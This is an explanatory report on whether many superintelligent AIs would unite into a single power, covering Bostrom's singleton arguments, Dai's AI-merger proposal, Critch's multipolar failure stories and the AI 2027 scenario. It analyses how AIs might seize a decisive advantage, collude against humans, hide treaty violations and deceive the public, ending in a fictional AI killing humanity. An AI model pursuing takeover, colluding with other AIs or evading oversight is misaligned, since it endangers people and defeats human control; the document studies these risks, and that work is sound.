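# Would a world of many superintelligent AIs become a single power?

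## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers on AI risk disagree about how many there would be and whether the number would matter for long. Several companies or states might build superintelligences at about the same time, and power might then stay divided among them. Some writers think this division would be temporary because they expect the AIs to merge, to make binding agreements after inspecting each other's code, or to be defeated by whichever AI pulls ahead. The world would then contain a single power, and research that assumes many independent AIs would no longer apply.

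The obvious objection comes from politics. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge remarked that when someone starts to take over, everyone else bands together to beat him. Much of the dispute is about whether superintelligences would do the same.

### The premises

The argument grew up piecemeal, over some twenty years of academic notes, mailing-list messages and forum posts. Assembled, it runs as follows:

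1. Several superintelligences with different goals exist.
2. At least one of three routes to unity operates: the AIs merge into a common successor, or they coordinate by inspecting each other's code, or one leader overtakes the rest.
3. The world therefore ends up under one agent, or under a bloc that acts as one agent would.
4. Analysis that assumes many independent AIs is therefore moot.

Premise 2 needs only one of its three routes, so the argument is hard to refute. A critic who rules out merging still has to address code inspection and the victorious leader. But the routes have different outcomes. A merged successor would have some of every party's goals, while a victorious leader would have only its own. Code inspection would leave all the AIs in place, with an agreement between them. Suppose someone gives each route a 30% chance and treats the three as independent. The chance that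 at least one operates is then about 66%, but this figure supports only the vague conclusion that one of these outcomes will occur. The chance of ending with one agent, which takes either a merger or a victorious leader, is 51%, and the chance of ending under a leader that ignores what the others wanted is 30%.

The clearest published version of the step from unity to mootness is in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), by the computer engineer Wei Dai. It concerns merging, which Dai had described in a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (2008), as something like two AIs creating a third. Dai was disagreeing with the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect property rights. Hanson argued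 that if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings, and he concluded that people should work to carry present legal institutions into the AI era. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, so to the extent that they can merge, such work would likely be futile.

Dai still considered how AIs with different designs would interact. In the same post, he warned that a "corrigible" AI, one that lets humans shut it down or change it, could probably not merge with an AI that isn't corrigible, and might lose out to its competitors for that reason. Easy coordination, if it comes, would therefore make some questions about multiple AIs urgent, even though it would make others pointless.

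### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to politics. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

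Under this definition, a singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom adds that it could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that those agents or their representatives could decide what it does. A singleton could even exist without a ruler if all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to hold the same basic values, because together they would count as one agency.

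A moral code could have the same effect. Bostrom imagines a code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can check who complies, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, the result is a singleton. In his account, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

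A definition this broad makes premise 3 easier to satisfy and premise 4 harder. A federation of AIs with courts, factions and elections could count as a singleton, but we would have to study the bargaining among its members to know how humans would fare under it.

This report uses the term *effective singleton* for several agents that remain distinct but act towards everyone else as one agent would. If they are at peace with each other, they may also meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. They could just as well be rivals who agree on little except how to treat outsiders.

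The opposite of a singleton is a *multipolar world*. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term loosely. In *Superintelligence 17*, a summary Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group, a multipolar scenario is one where no single agent takes over the world. That would include a world where one AI held nine-tenths of all resources and stopped there. A stricter definition, in which several agents with different goals hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest, is more useful for judging the collapse argument. According to Grace's summary, the distinction between a singleton and a multipolar world matters to researchers because predicting what happens in a multipolar world also requires knowing how the agents interact. If the collapse argument is right, they need that knowledge only until a single power emerges.

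Real cases may fall between unipolar and multipolar. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum essay, treats the two terms as ends of a spectrum, with one centrally controlled AI policing everybody at the unipolar extreme. Writers also disagree about how to count AIs that unify. Suppose five AIs with different goals agree on a compromise and set up a common system to carry it out. Someone who counts sets of goals would call this world multipolar, while someone who uses "multipolar" to mean there is a danger of conflict would call it unipolar, because that danger is gone. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every event and still disagree about whether the multipolar world had collapsed. The two ways of counting give the same answer only if the five AIs shut themselves down and leave behind one successor with one set of goals. The United States is similarly hard to classify, since it is one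 actor in diplomacy but some 330 million people with different aims at home.

### Decisive advantage and utility functions

The route through a single leader relies on a *decisive strategic advantage*. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition, a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination", and makes it stricter by requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage depends on the situation, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because the dominant party may need to be safe from present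 and future attack. An AI that could wreck civilisation but would perish in the process, for example, has no decisive strategic advantage.

Merging relies instead on *utility functions*. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. The expected utility of an action is

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome),

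which means: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, given the action, and add up the results. An agent that assigns 10 to outcome A, 4 to outcome B and 0 to outcome C will prefer an even gamble between A and C, worth 5, to B for certain, worth 4. If two AIs each have such a function, they can in principle combine the two into one and build a successor that maximises the combination.

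The assumption that superintelligences would have utility functions is a large one. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, makes it openly, claiming that an AI whose behaviour no utility function could describe would either not matter or end up as a tool of one whose behaviour fits such a function. Someone who rejects this has a reason to doubt that AIs would merge, but a leading AI with muddled goals could still overpower its rivals.

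### An analysis that collapse would make moot

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote one of the best-known accounts of how a world of many AIs could go wrong. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), he tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it.

In the main story, the "production web", technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that adopt it make deals faster, and the rest fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, until together they can operate without outside input. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people are sure that the companies are not serving humanity's long-term interests, the facilities are too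 well defended to switch off, and people depend on them too much for daily needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but machines do not.

Critch then changes the details. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate and keep pace, and countries with strict rules loosen them or lose their importance. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce is the same whoever takes each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler soon catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who worked on the concept with him, says that roles in such a process, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain more than the choices of any particular firm do. Critch thinks that giving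 each AI better goals would help, but that people would also have to lower the competitive pressure and change how the companies deal with one another.

If a singleton formed early, one agent would control all the companies, so they would no longer compete and that remedy would be unnecessary. What happened to people would depend on the agent's goals, and work on competition between AIs would have been wasted. People would not necessarily be safer. Critch says that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the early days of the software boom to yield productive business practices. A merger of such companies could inherit those objectives and use up the oxygen even without competition.

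Whether collapse into a single power is good or bad for humans depends partly on how it happens. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, in their draft on the polarity problem, consider a case where each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being friendly to humans. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be on humanity's side. They think this second world is probably safer, provided that lasting wars between the AIs are rare. Conquest by one AI would lose this benefit. Merging might keep some of it, since a friendly AI with bargaining power could negotiate for the merged AI to have some concern for humans.

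### Three meanings of "collapse"

Premise 3 runs together conclusions that need different evidence.

| What happens | Evidence it needs | What multi-agent analysis still covers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent remains | AIs can build a successor that all of them trust, or a leader can defeat or outgrow every rival and every coalition of rivals | The period before unity |
| Many agents remain and act as one towards each other | Agreements that cover every serious dispute and hold when the balance of power shifts | The terms of the agreements, and whether they last |
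| Many agents remain and act as one only towards humans | Each AI gains more by siding with other AIs than by siding with humans | Trade, arms races and war among the AIs |

The last row is the easiest to mistake for the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out belongs in that row, at least as far as humans are concerned, and it could be true even if the AIs later fought one another. Critch's fastest story contains an example. Three decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that make deals and hold money without human managers, begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the other two. To avoid a conflict, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of a later war.

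For the humans in the story, this is little different from having a single ruler. Yet no singleton exists. The leader has not overruled the others, none of them have merged, and the arms race continues, though a singleton in Bostrom's sense could solve that sort of problem. If the three went to war, someone who had modelled them as one agent would not have predicted it. The story is only an illustration, but it shows that evidence of AIs cooperating against humans would not establish that they had become one power in any fuller sense.

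### Months or centuries

Bostrom's hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will "(eventually)" form a singleton. He thought this more likely true than not, and he set no date. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through a case in which the second AI arrives months after the first, while an attack takes only days to prepare. Evidence that a singleton will form eventually, such as the long growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states, lends almost no support to the claim that one will form quickly. A stable balance over the first few decades also wouldn't refute the claim that one will form eventually. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside factors restrain the AIs before any of them gains a decisive advantage, but a later shift in power may still produce a singleton.

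Whether multi-agent analysis is moot depends more on how quickly a singleton forms than on whether one eventually does. The factories in Critch's fastest story start to spread at about the beginning of the second year, and in the slower stories the companies replace most of their human workers within a few years. A singleton that formed within weeks of the first superintelligence would prevent all of this. One that formed after three centuries would come too late to matter to anybody in the stories, and multi-agent analysis would have covered every decision that humans could still make.

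If several AIs merge into a common successor, the weight each AI's goals receive presumably depends on how much power it holds when they strike the bargain. Even a short multipolar period could therefore determine the singleton's goals for the rest of its existence.

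## Bostrom's reasons for expecting a single power

Bostrom gave his reasons for expecting a singleton in a 2005 note, a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002. He called the question open and judged the hypothesis "more likely true than not", which could mean a credence of 51% or 95%. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he returned to the subject and focused on the period around the arrival of the first superintelligence. Until recently, most discussion of advanced AI assumed a singleton, according to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), so the strength of his reasons matters a good deal.

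### The trend towards larger units

Bostrom first argues from history. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and today there are also multinational organisations, regional alliances and international governing bodies. He thinks extrapolating this trend points to a singleton.

The last items on his list differ in kind from the earlier ones, because a nation state can overrule the cities inside it, while an alliance or an international body mostly depends on the consent of its strongest members. It's also unclear what the trend is supposed to be measured by. Suppose the largest power grows from 10% to 40% of the world's resources while three others hold 20% each. Its share has quadrupled, but its three rivals together still hold more. The number of units has even risen in recent history, with the United Nations growing from 51 members in 1945 to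 193 now. But most of those states could not resist a great power, so counting them is a poor measure too. For a singleton to form, the number of parties able to resist the strongest must fall to zero, and the note gives no figures for that number.

The final step may also be harder than the earlier ones. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay against the hypothesis, claims that political units hold together only while they face resistance from outside. If so, rivalry made states grow, and the pressure to unite would fade as the last rivals disappeared. Bostrom suggests that people might come to support a singleton even without an outside enemy, especially after a catastrophe, because it could solve problems such as arms races. He points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But the great powers kept their independence in both bodies.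 Bostrom also allows that if a singleton's disadvantages outweighed its benefits, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

The changes in the list took thousands of years, but a defender of the extrapolation could measure the trend by economic growth instead of years. Bostrom cites estimates by Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer times, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another change of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. A century of industrial growth contains about 16 doublings, which would then take about seven months. A single power might therefore emerge quite soon, but only if political unification keeps pace with the economy. The industrial era is poor evidence for that because so many new states appeared during it. Bostrom says he puts little weight on the growth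 pattern.

### Technology and permanence

The second reason in the 2005 note is that some expected technologies would make a singleton easier to form. Bostrom lists better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communication technology and AI. He thinks cryptography could work against singletons that rely on strong central control, particularly as more of life moves online. He doesn't estimate which effect would be larger.

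Several of these technologies would help a ruler control its subjects, which is different from bringing equals under one ruler. Reliable lie detection, for example, could help a dictator find conspirators. It could also let two rival powers check each other's compliance with an arms treaty, making it safer for them to stay separate.

His third reason is that a technological lead could create a single power much faster. An agency that made a breakthrough in AI, or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), might use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

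Bostrom adds that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. *Paths to singleton* treats singletons as always stable, arguing that an established one would have the motive and ability to suppress any rival.

This asymmetry is much of the reason to expect a singleton eventually. Suppose a multipolar world has a 1% chance each year of becoming a singleton, and singletons never break up. The probability that it is still multipolar after n years is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% after ten years, 37% after a hundred and less than 0.01% after a thousand. Someone could therefore be almost certain of the singleton hypothesis and still expect the world to remain multipolar for the first decade. If singletons also had a 1% chance of breaking up each year, one would still form sooner or later, but in the long run the world would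 be under one only about half the time.

An essay in Palladium argues that a singleton would break up. Any large power needs specialised parts, such as armies, industries and intelligence agencies, and these acquire interests of their own. With no outside enemy to fear, they compete for independence from one another. The essay suggests that even a single AI's data centres on the two coasts of the United States might end up in armed conflict. Its evidence comes mostly from human minds and states, and from researchers' failure to design an agent that provably keeps its goals and stays in one piece. But a thousand copies of one program with one goal are not much like a thousand ambitious officials, and the lack of a proof that an agent is stable doesn't show that it will fall apart. The essay gives some reason to doubt that a singleton would last "perpetually", but its evidence is far too weak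 to show that no singleton is possible, as it concludes.

### How far ahead the leader would be

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The answer depends on the length of the "takeoff" (the transition from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence) and the gap between the first project and the second.

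Bostrom estimates the gap from six technologies that the superpowers thought strategically important. The table gives his dates and the lags between the first and second country.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag (months) | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | United Kingdom, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | United Kingdom, 1957 |
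| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | United Kingdom, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | United Kingdom, 1979 |

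Bostrom warns that the lags are approximate and often "somewhat arbitrary", because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. For example, his 36-month lag for the fusion bomb fits the Soviet test of 1955, which he calls the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb, but the first Soviet test to involve fusion came in 1953, only about nine months after the American one.

Bostrom concludes that the leading project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The second country to develop a technology often had help from spies and published work, and knowing that something could be done encouraged others to try. Lags have shrunk over the centuries from extremes such as silk, which China kept secret for over two thousand years. But he thinks they can only get so short, because some projects will always have better staff or better luck. A fast takeoff, lasting hours, days or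 weeks, would probably be over before the second project began its own. A slow one, lasting years or decades, would probably have several projects in it at once. With a takeoff of intermediate length, either could happen.

Even projects whose takeoffs overlap may end up far apart. In one of Bostrom's examples, the leader has a six-month head start and each takeoff lasts a year. An AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom says this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

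In the same example, a rival more than three months behind will still be short of the crossover when the leader finishes. Five of the six historical lags were longer than that. With the one-month lag of human spaceflight, the rival would already be two months past the crossover. So the historical record mostly supports Bostrom, provided that the takeoff has this shape. If the last stage took two years instead of three months, only the three longest lags would keep the rival short of the crossover.

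Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, objects that whoever reaches superintelligence first might not gain a decisive advantage, or might not want to use it to rule the world. Wu points out that a discovery takes time to turn into power. For example, German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. In the meantime, rivals need only find a way to resist, which usually takes less time than finding a way to dominate. The leader might also run into diminishing returns, or might not know that some of its competitors exist. None of the six leads in the table, including the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, ended in world domination.

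Wu's objection works against the claim that a singleton is inevitable, but it is weaker against Bostrom's claim that one is likely. Wu's claim that resistance is quicker than domination matters more, but Wu supports it with little beyond the nuclear case, and it could fail if the leader's attack took only hours.

Other readers of the chapter also disagree about speed. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised everyone else. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another commenter had suggested that a project wouldn't have to match the whole world economy, since overcoming the relevant armies might be enough. Christiano replied that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be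 smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose a thousandfold. The size of the lead needed therefore depends on what the leader can attack, which neither of them could settle by comparing budgets.

### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom lists five things that might stop a human organisation from using a decisive advantage, and explains why each might not stop an AI.

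People and states usually get less from each extra unit of a resource. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. Both gambles leave the expected amount of resources unchanged, because 0.5 × 2 and 0.1 × 10 both equal 1. But to someone who values resources by their square root, the gambles are worth only about 0.71 and 0.32, compared with 1 for declining them. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their quantity would be indifferent to these gambles, and would take them if the odds were any better.

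People also follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the benefit, or stop once they have enough. They are often unsure what would follow a takeover, and they know that revolutions tend to disappoint. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might have no such rules and might foresee the consequences more clearly.

Conspirators must also worry about each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five can exclude the other fifteen. Anyone might end up on the losing side, so everyone has some reason to respect the existing rules. An AI that was a single unified agent would not have this problem, though Bostrom adds in an endnote that its human controllers might, if it had any.

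Finally, conquest does great harm, which discourages it. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused death and suffering on an almost unthinkable scale, even when only the United States had nuclear weapons. But a power that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted to strike first.

These arguments show that an AI *could* lack the usual restraints, but they are much less informative about how often AIs would lack them. Wu suggests that controlling the world might not be the best option for an AI with several objectives and varied needs, even if power would be useful. Bostrom himself says that AIs whose wants could be satisfied with limited resources would prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a fight in which they might get nothing.

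Any attacker would also remain somewhat unsure that its attack would succeed. Rodriguez, summarising an interview about AI and nuclear weapons, notes that nobody can test a real first strike on its actual target. Greater intelligence might reduce this uncertainty without removing it, and an AI that already had a comfortable position would have more to lose by being wrong.

This route leads to a singleton only if both conditions hold. For example, if the leader has a 60% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and a 70% chance of then using it, the chance of a singleton by this route is 42%.

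### A singleton that forms later

A world that stayed divided through the arrival of superintelligence might still unite afterwards. In chapter 11, Bostrom describes three ways this could happen.

One reason is that a second technological transition might follow the first. For example, the first superintelligences might be emulations (software copies of human brains) that then invent a far more capable self-improving AI. By then, research might run thousands or millions of times faster than human research, so even a short lead would be a large advantage. At a thousand times human speed, a three-day lead amounts to about eight years of human research, more than any lag in the table. But Bostrom points out that this effect would disappear if ideas spread faster by the same factor. If they spread a thousand times faster, the 49 months that the Soviet Union needed to match the American bomb would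 shrink to a day and a half.

He also thinks a leader might be more willing to attack at this stage. Digital minds can keep backups, so a counterattack that killed nine-tenths of them would be a weak deterrent if they could soon be restored. But the victims of a first strike could also restore themselves from backups, so the attacker would have to find every copy to be sure it had won.

One organisation might also become supreme simply by growing. Bostrom draws on Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which describes groups of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such an organisation would avoid much of the office politics and supervision that make large human organisations inefficient. Bostrom admits that machine intelligence could instead favour fragmentation.

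The remaining possibility is a treaty. A group of superintelligences would have much to gain from one, since they could avoid wars and arms races and settle space at a sensible pace. Bostrom notes that humans also have much to gain from cooperation but often fail to cooperate. The parties may quarrel over how to divide the benefits or doubt that the others will keep their word.

One difficulty is detecting treaty violations. AIs might have better ways to inspect one another, but also better ways to hide. Digital minds could design a weapon while leaving little physical trace. Even reliable lie detection could fail, because a leader could order subordinates to break the treaty in secret and then erase the memory of giving the order. Bostrom suggests that states could agree to regular tests of whether their officials intend to evade any treaty, but the tests would have to begin before anyone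 could prepare such a trick.

Detection also isn't enough if a cheat can gain so much that it no longer cares how the others respond. Someone must then be able to force it to comply. Bostrom proposes an independent agency with enough military strength to enforce the treaty against one or several of its members. All the parties would oversee the agency's design together. He says that if the treaty covered rival states' vital security interests, this agency would in effect have to be a singleton. Its founders would have to build a powerful agent that reliably did what they had agreed, though he thinks superintelligent founders would be far better placed to do this than we are.

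An enforcement agency would not necessarily be a singleton. If there were ten equally strong AIs and an agency three times as strong as any one of them, the agency could defeat one or two cheats, and more with the loyal members' help, but all ten together could abolish it. The agency alone would not meet Bostrom's definition, because it couldn't prevent every threat to its own supremacy. The whole treaty system might meet it, since he counts a set of global norms with effective enforcement as a possible singleton. The system would last only as long as enough members supported it.

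Setting up the agency would also be risky. While it was weaker than the strongest member, it could not make that member comply, and a member that expected to do badly under the treaty would have a reason to act before the agency was ready.

Bostrom thinks a treaty might produce a singleton "almost immediately" in an initially multipolar world. He sees no clear reason for a long delay if the parties are ever going to agree. If they don't agree, he thinks they may fight. One coalition might win and form a singleton, or the conflict might go on indefinitely and a singleton might never form.

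## Two AIs that merge into one successor

An agency that enforces a treaty between AIs has to be strong enough to coerce the AIs that set it up. Two AIs could avoid the need for such an agency by merging. They would replace themselves with one successor that pursues an agreed combination of their goals, and neither would remain to break the agreement. Writers on AI forums often call such a deal a "value handshake".

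The proposal grew out of a comparison with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they have to pay to negotiate and enforce contracts. They can also merge, but the merged company has more managers and employees whose interests differ from the owners'. In 2008, Dai suggested that AIs would avoid this second problem because they could build a successor with only the interests they had agreed on. He thought any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton.

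He expected less of minds that can rewrite themselves but can't merge. The members of a group could all adopt the same combined goals, with a trusted third party checking that they did. Groups could keep joining this way until only two remained, and then there would be no third party left to check.

Dai developed the idea in 2009 on the forum LessWrong, where others were discussing AIs that read each other's code before they act. He conjectured that AIs could reach the same agreements by merging as by reading each other's code. In 2019, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* presented merging as one example of a broader claim, that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can.

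### How the merger would work

The procedure has five steps:

1. Each AI discloses its goals and its resources.
2. They bargain over how much weight the successor will give to each AI's goals.
3. They build the successor together, at a site that both monitor.
4. Each AI checks that the successor will do what they agreed.
5. Both hand over their resources and shut down.

Dai thought checking the successor would be fairly easy, since watching a new machine being built should be simpler than proving what code an existing AI runs. Handing over resources looks more dangerous, because the AI that goes first might get nothing in return. To remove this risk, Dai proposed designing the successor so that if only the first AI hands over its resources, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted.

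Other participants in the 2009 discussion modeled the proposal as a simple game. Each AI submits a joint plan and a fallback. If the joint plans match, a machine carries out the plan. Otherwise, each AI plays its fallback. An outcome can be stable in this game if it gives each AI at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. A great many outcomes usually meet this condition, so merging could enforce a bargain but wouldn't determine which bargain the AIs would strike. Dai accepted this and said he had been trying to remove the need for courts, not the need for bargaining.

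The players in the game are also given a working machine. When another participant asked for a version simple enough to program, Dai described a construction service that faithfully builds whatever the players submit. In practice the AIs would have to do that work themselves, and each would have to check a design that a rival superintelligence had helped to write. Each would also have to make sure that the other had shut down and had not hidden a copy.

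### What the successor would maximise

Dai's original suggestion was that the successor should maximise a weighted sum of the two utility functions,

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. The economist John Harsanyi had proved a theorem that supports this form. Suppose that two parties and the agent acting for them all maximise expected utility and all assign the same probabilities to events. If the agent is indifferent whenever both parties are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, and if it also favours whatever both of them favour, the weights can be positive.

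A graph shows why the result holds. Each point is a plan the successor could follow, with the first AI's expected utility on one axis and the second's on the other. Choosing between two plans by flipping a weighted coin gives a point on the line between them, so the points fill a shape without dents. The plans worth considering are "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other plan is better for one AI without being worse for the other. They lie along the upper right edge of the shape. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the relative weights on the two AIs' utilities.

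The weights mean little until the AIs agree on a common scale for their utilities. If one AI multiplied all its utilities by ten, its preferences would stay the same, but the successor would count that AI's goals ten times as heavily at the same weight.

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, soon found cases where his own formula failed. In one, an AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a successor could achieve the first goal with 99% probability or the second with 98%. With equal weights it would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Choosing the goal by coin flip would give the two AIs chances of 49.5% and 49%, which both might accept. But a successor that maximises the weighted sum of their utilities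 would not flip the coin, because always choosing paperclips scores higher. The AIs could avoid this problem by flipping the coin before they build the successor.

His other case is harder to fix because the AIs disagree about the facts. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each try costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and a dollar's best alternative use at 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 from trying it, so it would try neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so neither would agree to merge.

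Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a successor should do when its makers disagree. It shouldn't average their beliefs. To be Pareto optimal, it must judge how well a plan serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and it must change the weights as it learns. After the successor has observed some events, each party's weight becomes proportional to

original weight × the probability that party had given to those events.

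Weight therefore moves towards the party whose predictions come true. If the parties give the same probability to every event, the weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's formula as a special case.

Critch illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will give the cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing. This is in effect a bet, and no robot with fixed weights can offer both of them as much. If the weights start out equal, a red tint shifts the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and the robot gives her the cake.

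Someone who thought red and green equally likely would consider this a bad deal, since each party would get only 15 on average. The plan is optimal only according to the two parties' own beliefs, which can't both be right.

AIs that merged would be bargaining over control of the successor's goals. Suppose that two AIs start with equal weights, and that ten events then occur, each of which the first AI had given a 60% chance and the second 50%. The first AI's weight rises from 50% to about 86%. Over a long period, an AI that consistently forecast slightly worse could lose nearly all its influence, and a merger of equals would end much as a victory for one side would. But Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Superintelligences that had pooled their evidence might disagree very little, and then the weights would hardly change.

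### How the balance of power sets the terms

The deal each AI can get depends on what would happen without one. For example, two AIs could fight over resources worth 1. The first would win with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the first and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the second. These add up to 0.80, so peace saves 0.20. If the AIs divide the saving equally, they end up with 0.58 and 0.42.

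The equal division is an assumption. Any deal that gives the first AI between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both AIs at least as well off as war would. This range shifts with the military balance, as the table shows for an equal division of the saving.

| First AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Value of fighting (first, second) | Shares after a merger (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.58, 0.42 |
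| 90% | 20% | 0.72, 0.08 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.18, 0.02 | 0.58, 0.42 |

If war would be very destructive, the two AIs' shares are closer together, because most of what each AI gets comes from avoiding the war. But if war would destroy only a fifth of what is at stake, an AI that raises its chance of victory by ten percentage points raises its share by eight points, and it would keep that gain for as long as the successor lasted.

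So the balance of power still matters when a merger is coming. If anything, AIs that expect to merge soon have a strong reason to arm first, and their alliances and human efforts to influence them could change what the successor cares about.

Setting the weights equal to the shares doesn't always produce those shares. If both AIs value resources in direct proportion to their quantity, a successor with weights of 0.58 and 0.42 will give everything to the first AI, because each unit scores 0.58 when it serves the first and 0.42 when it serves the second. Critch notes that weights may not single out the division the parties want, and suggests slightly altering the parties' utility functions. If the successor valued each AI's share by its logarithm, so that every doubling counted equally, the same weights would split the resources exactly 58:42. The AIs could also write the shares directly into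 the successor's instructions.

### The treaty AI in *AI 2027*

The best-known story of such a merger is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Both of its endings include a jointly designed AI named Consensus-1.

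In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the American system Agent-5 and the Chinese system DeepCent-2 both have goals that their makers never intended. By 2029 the two countries are full of new weapons, and the AIs propose that a common successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, neither of which cares whether America and China flourish, although the public is told that Consensus-1 will want this. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

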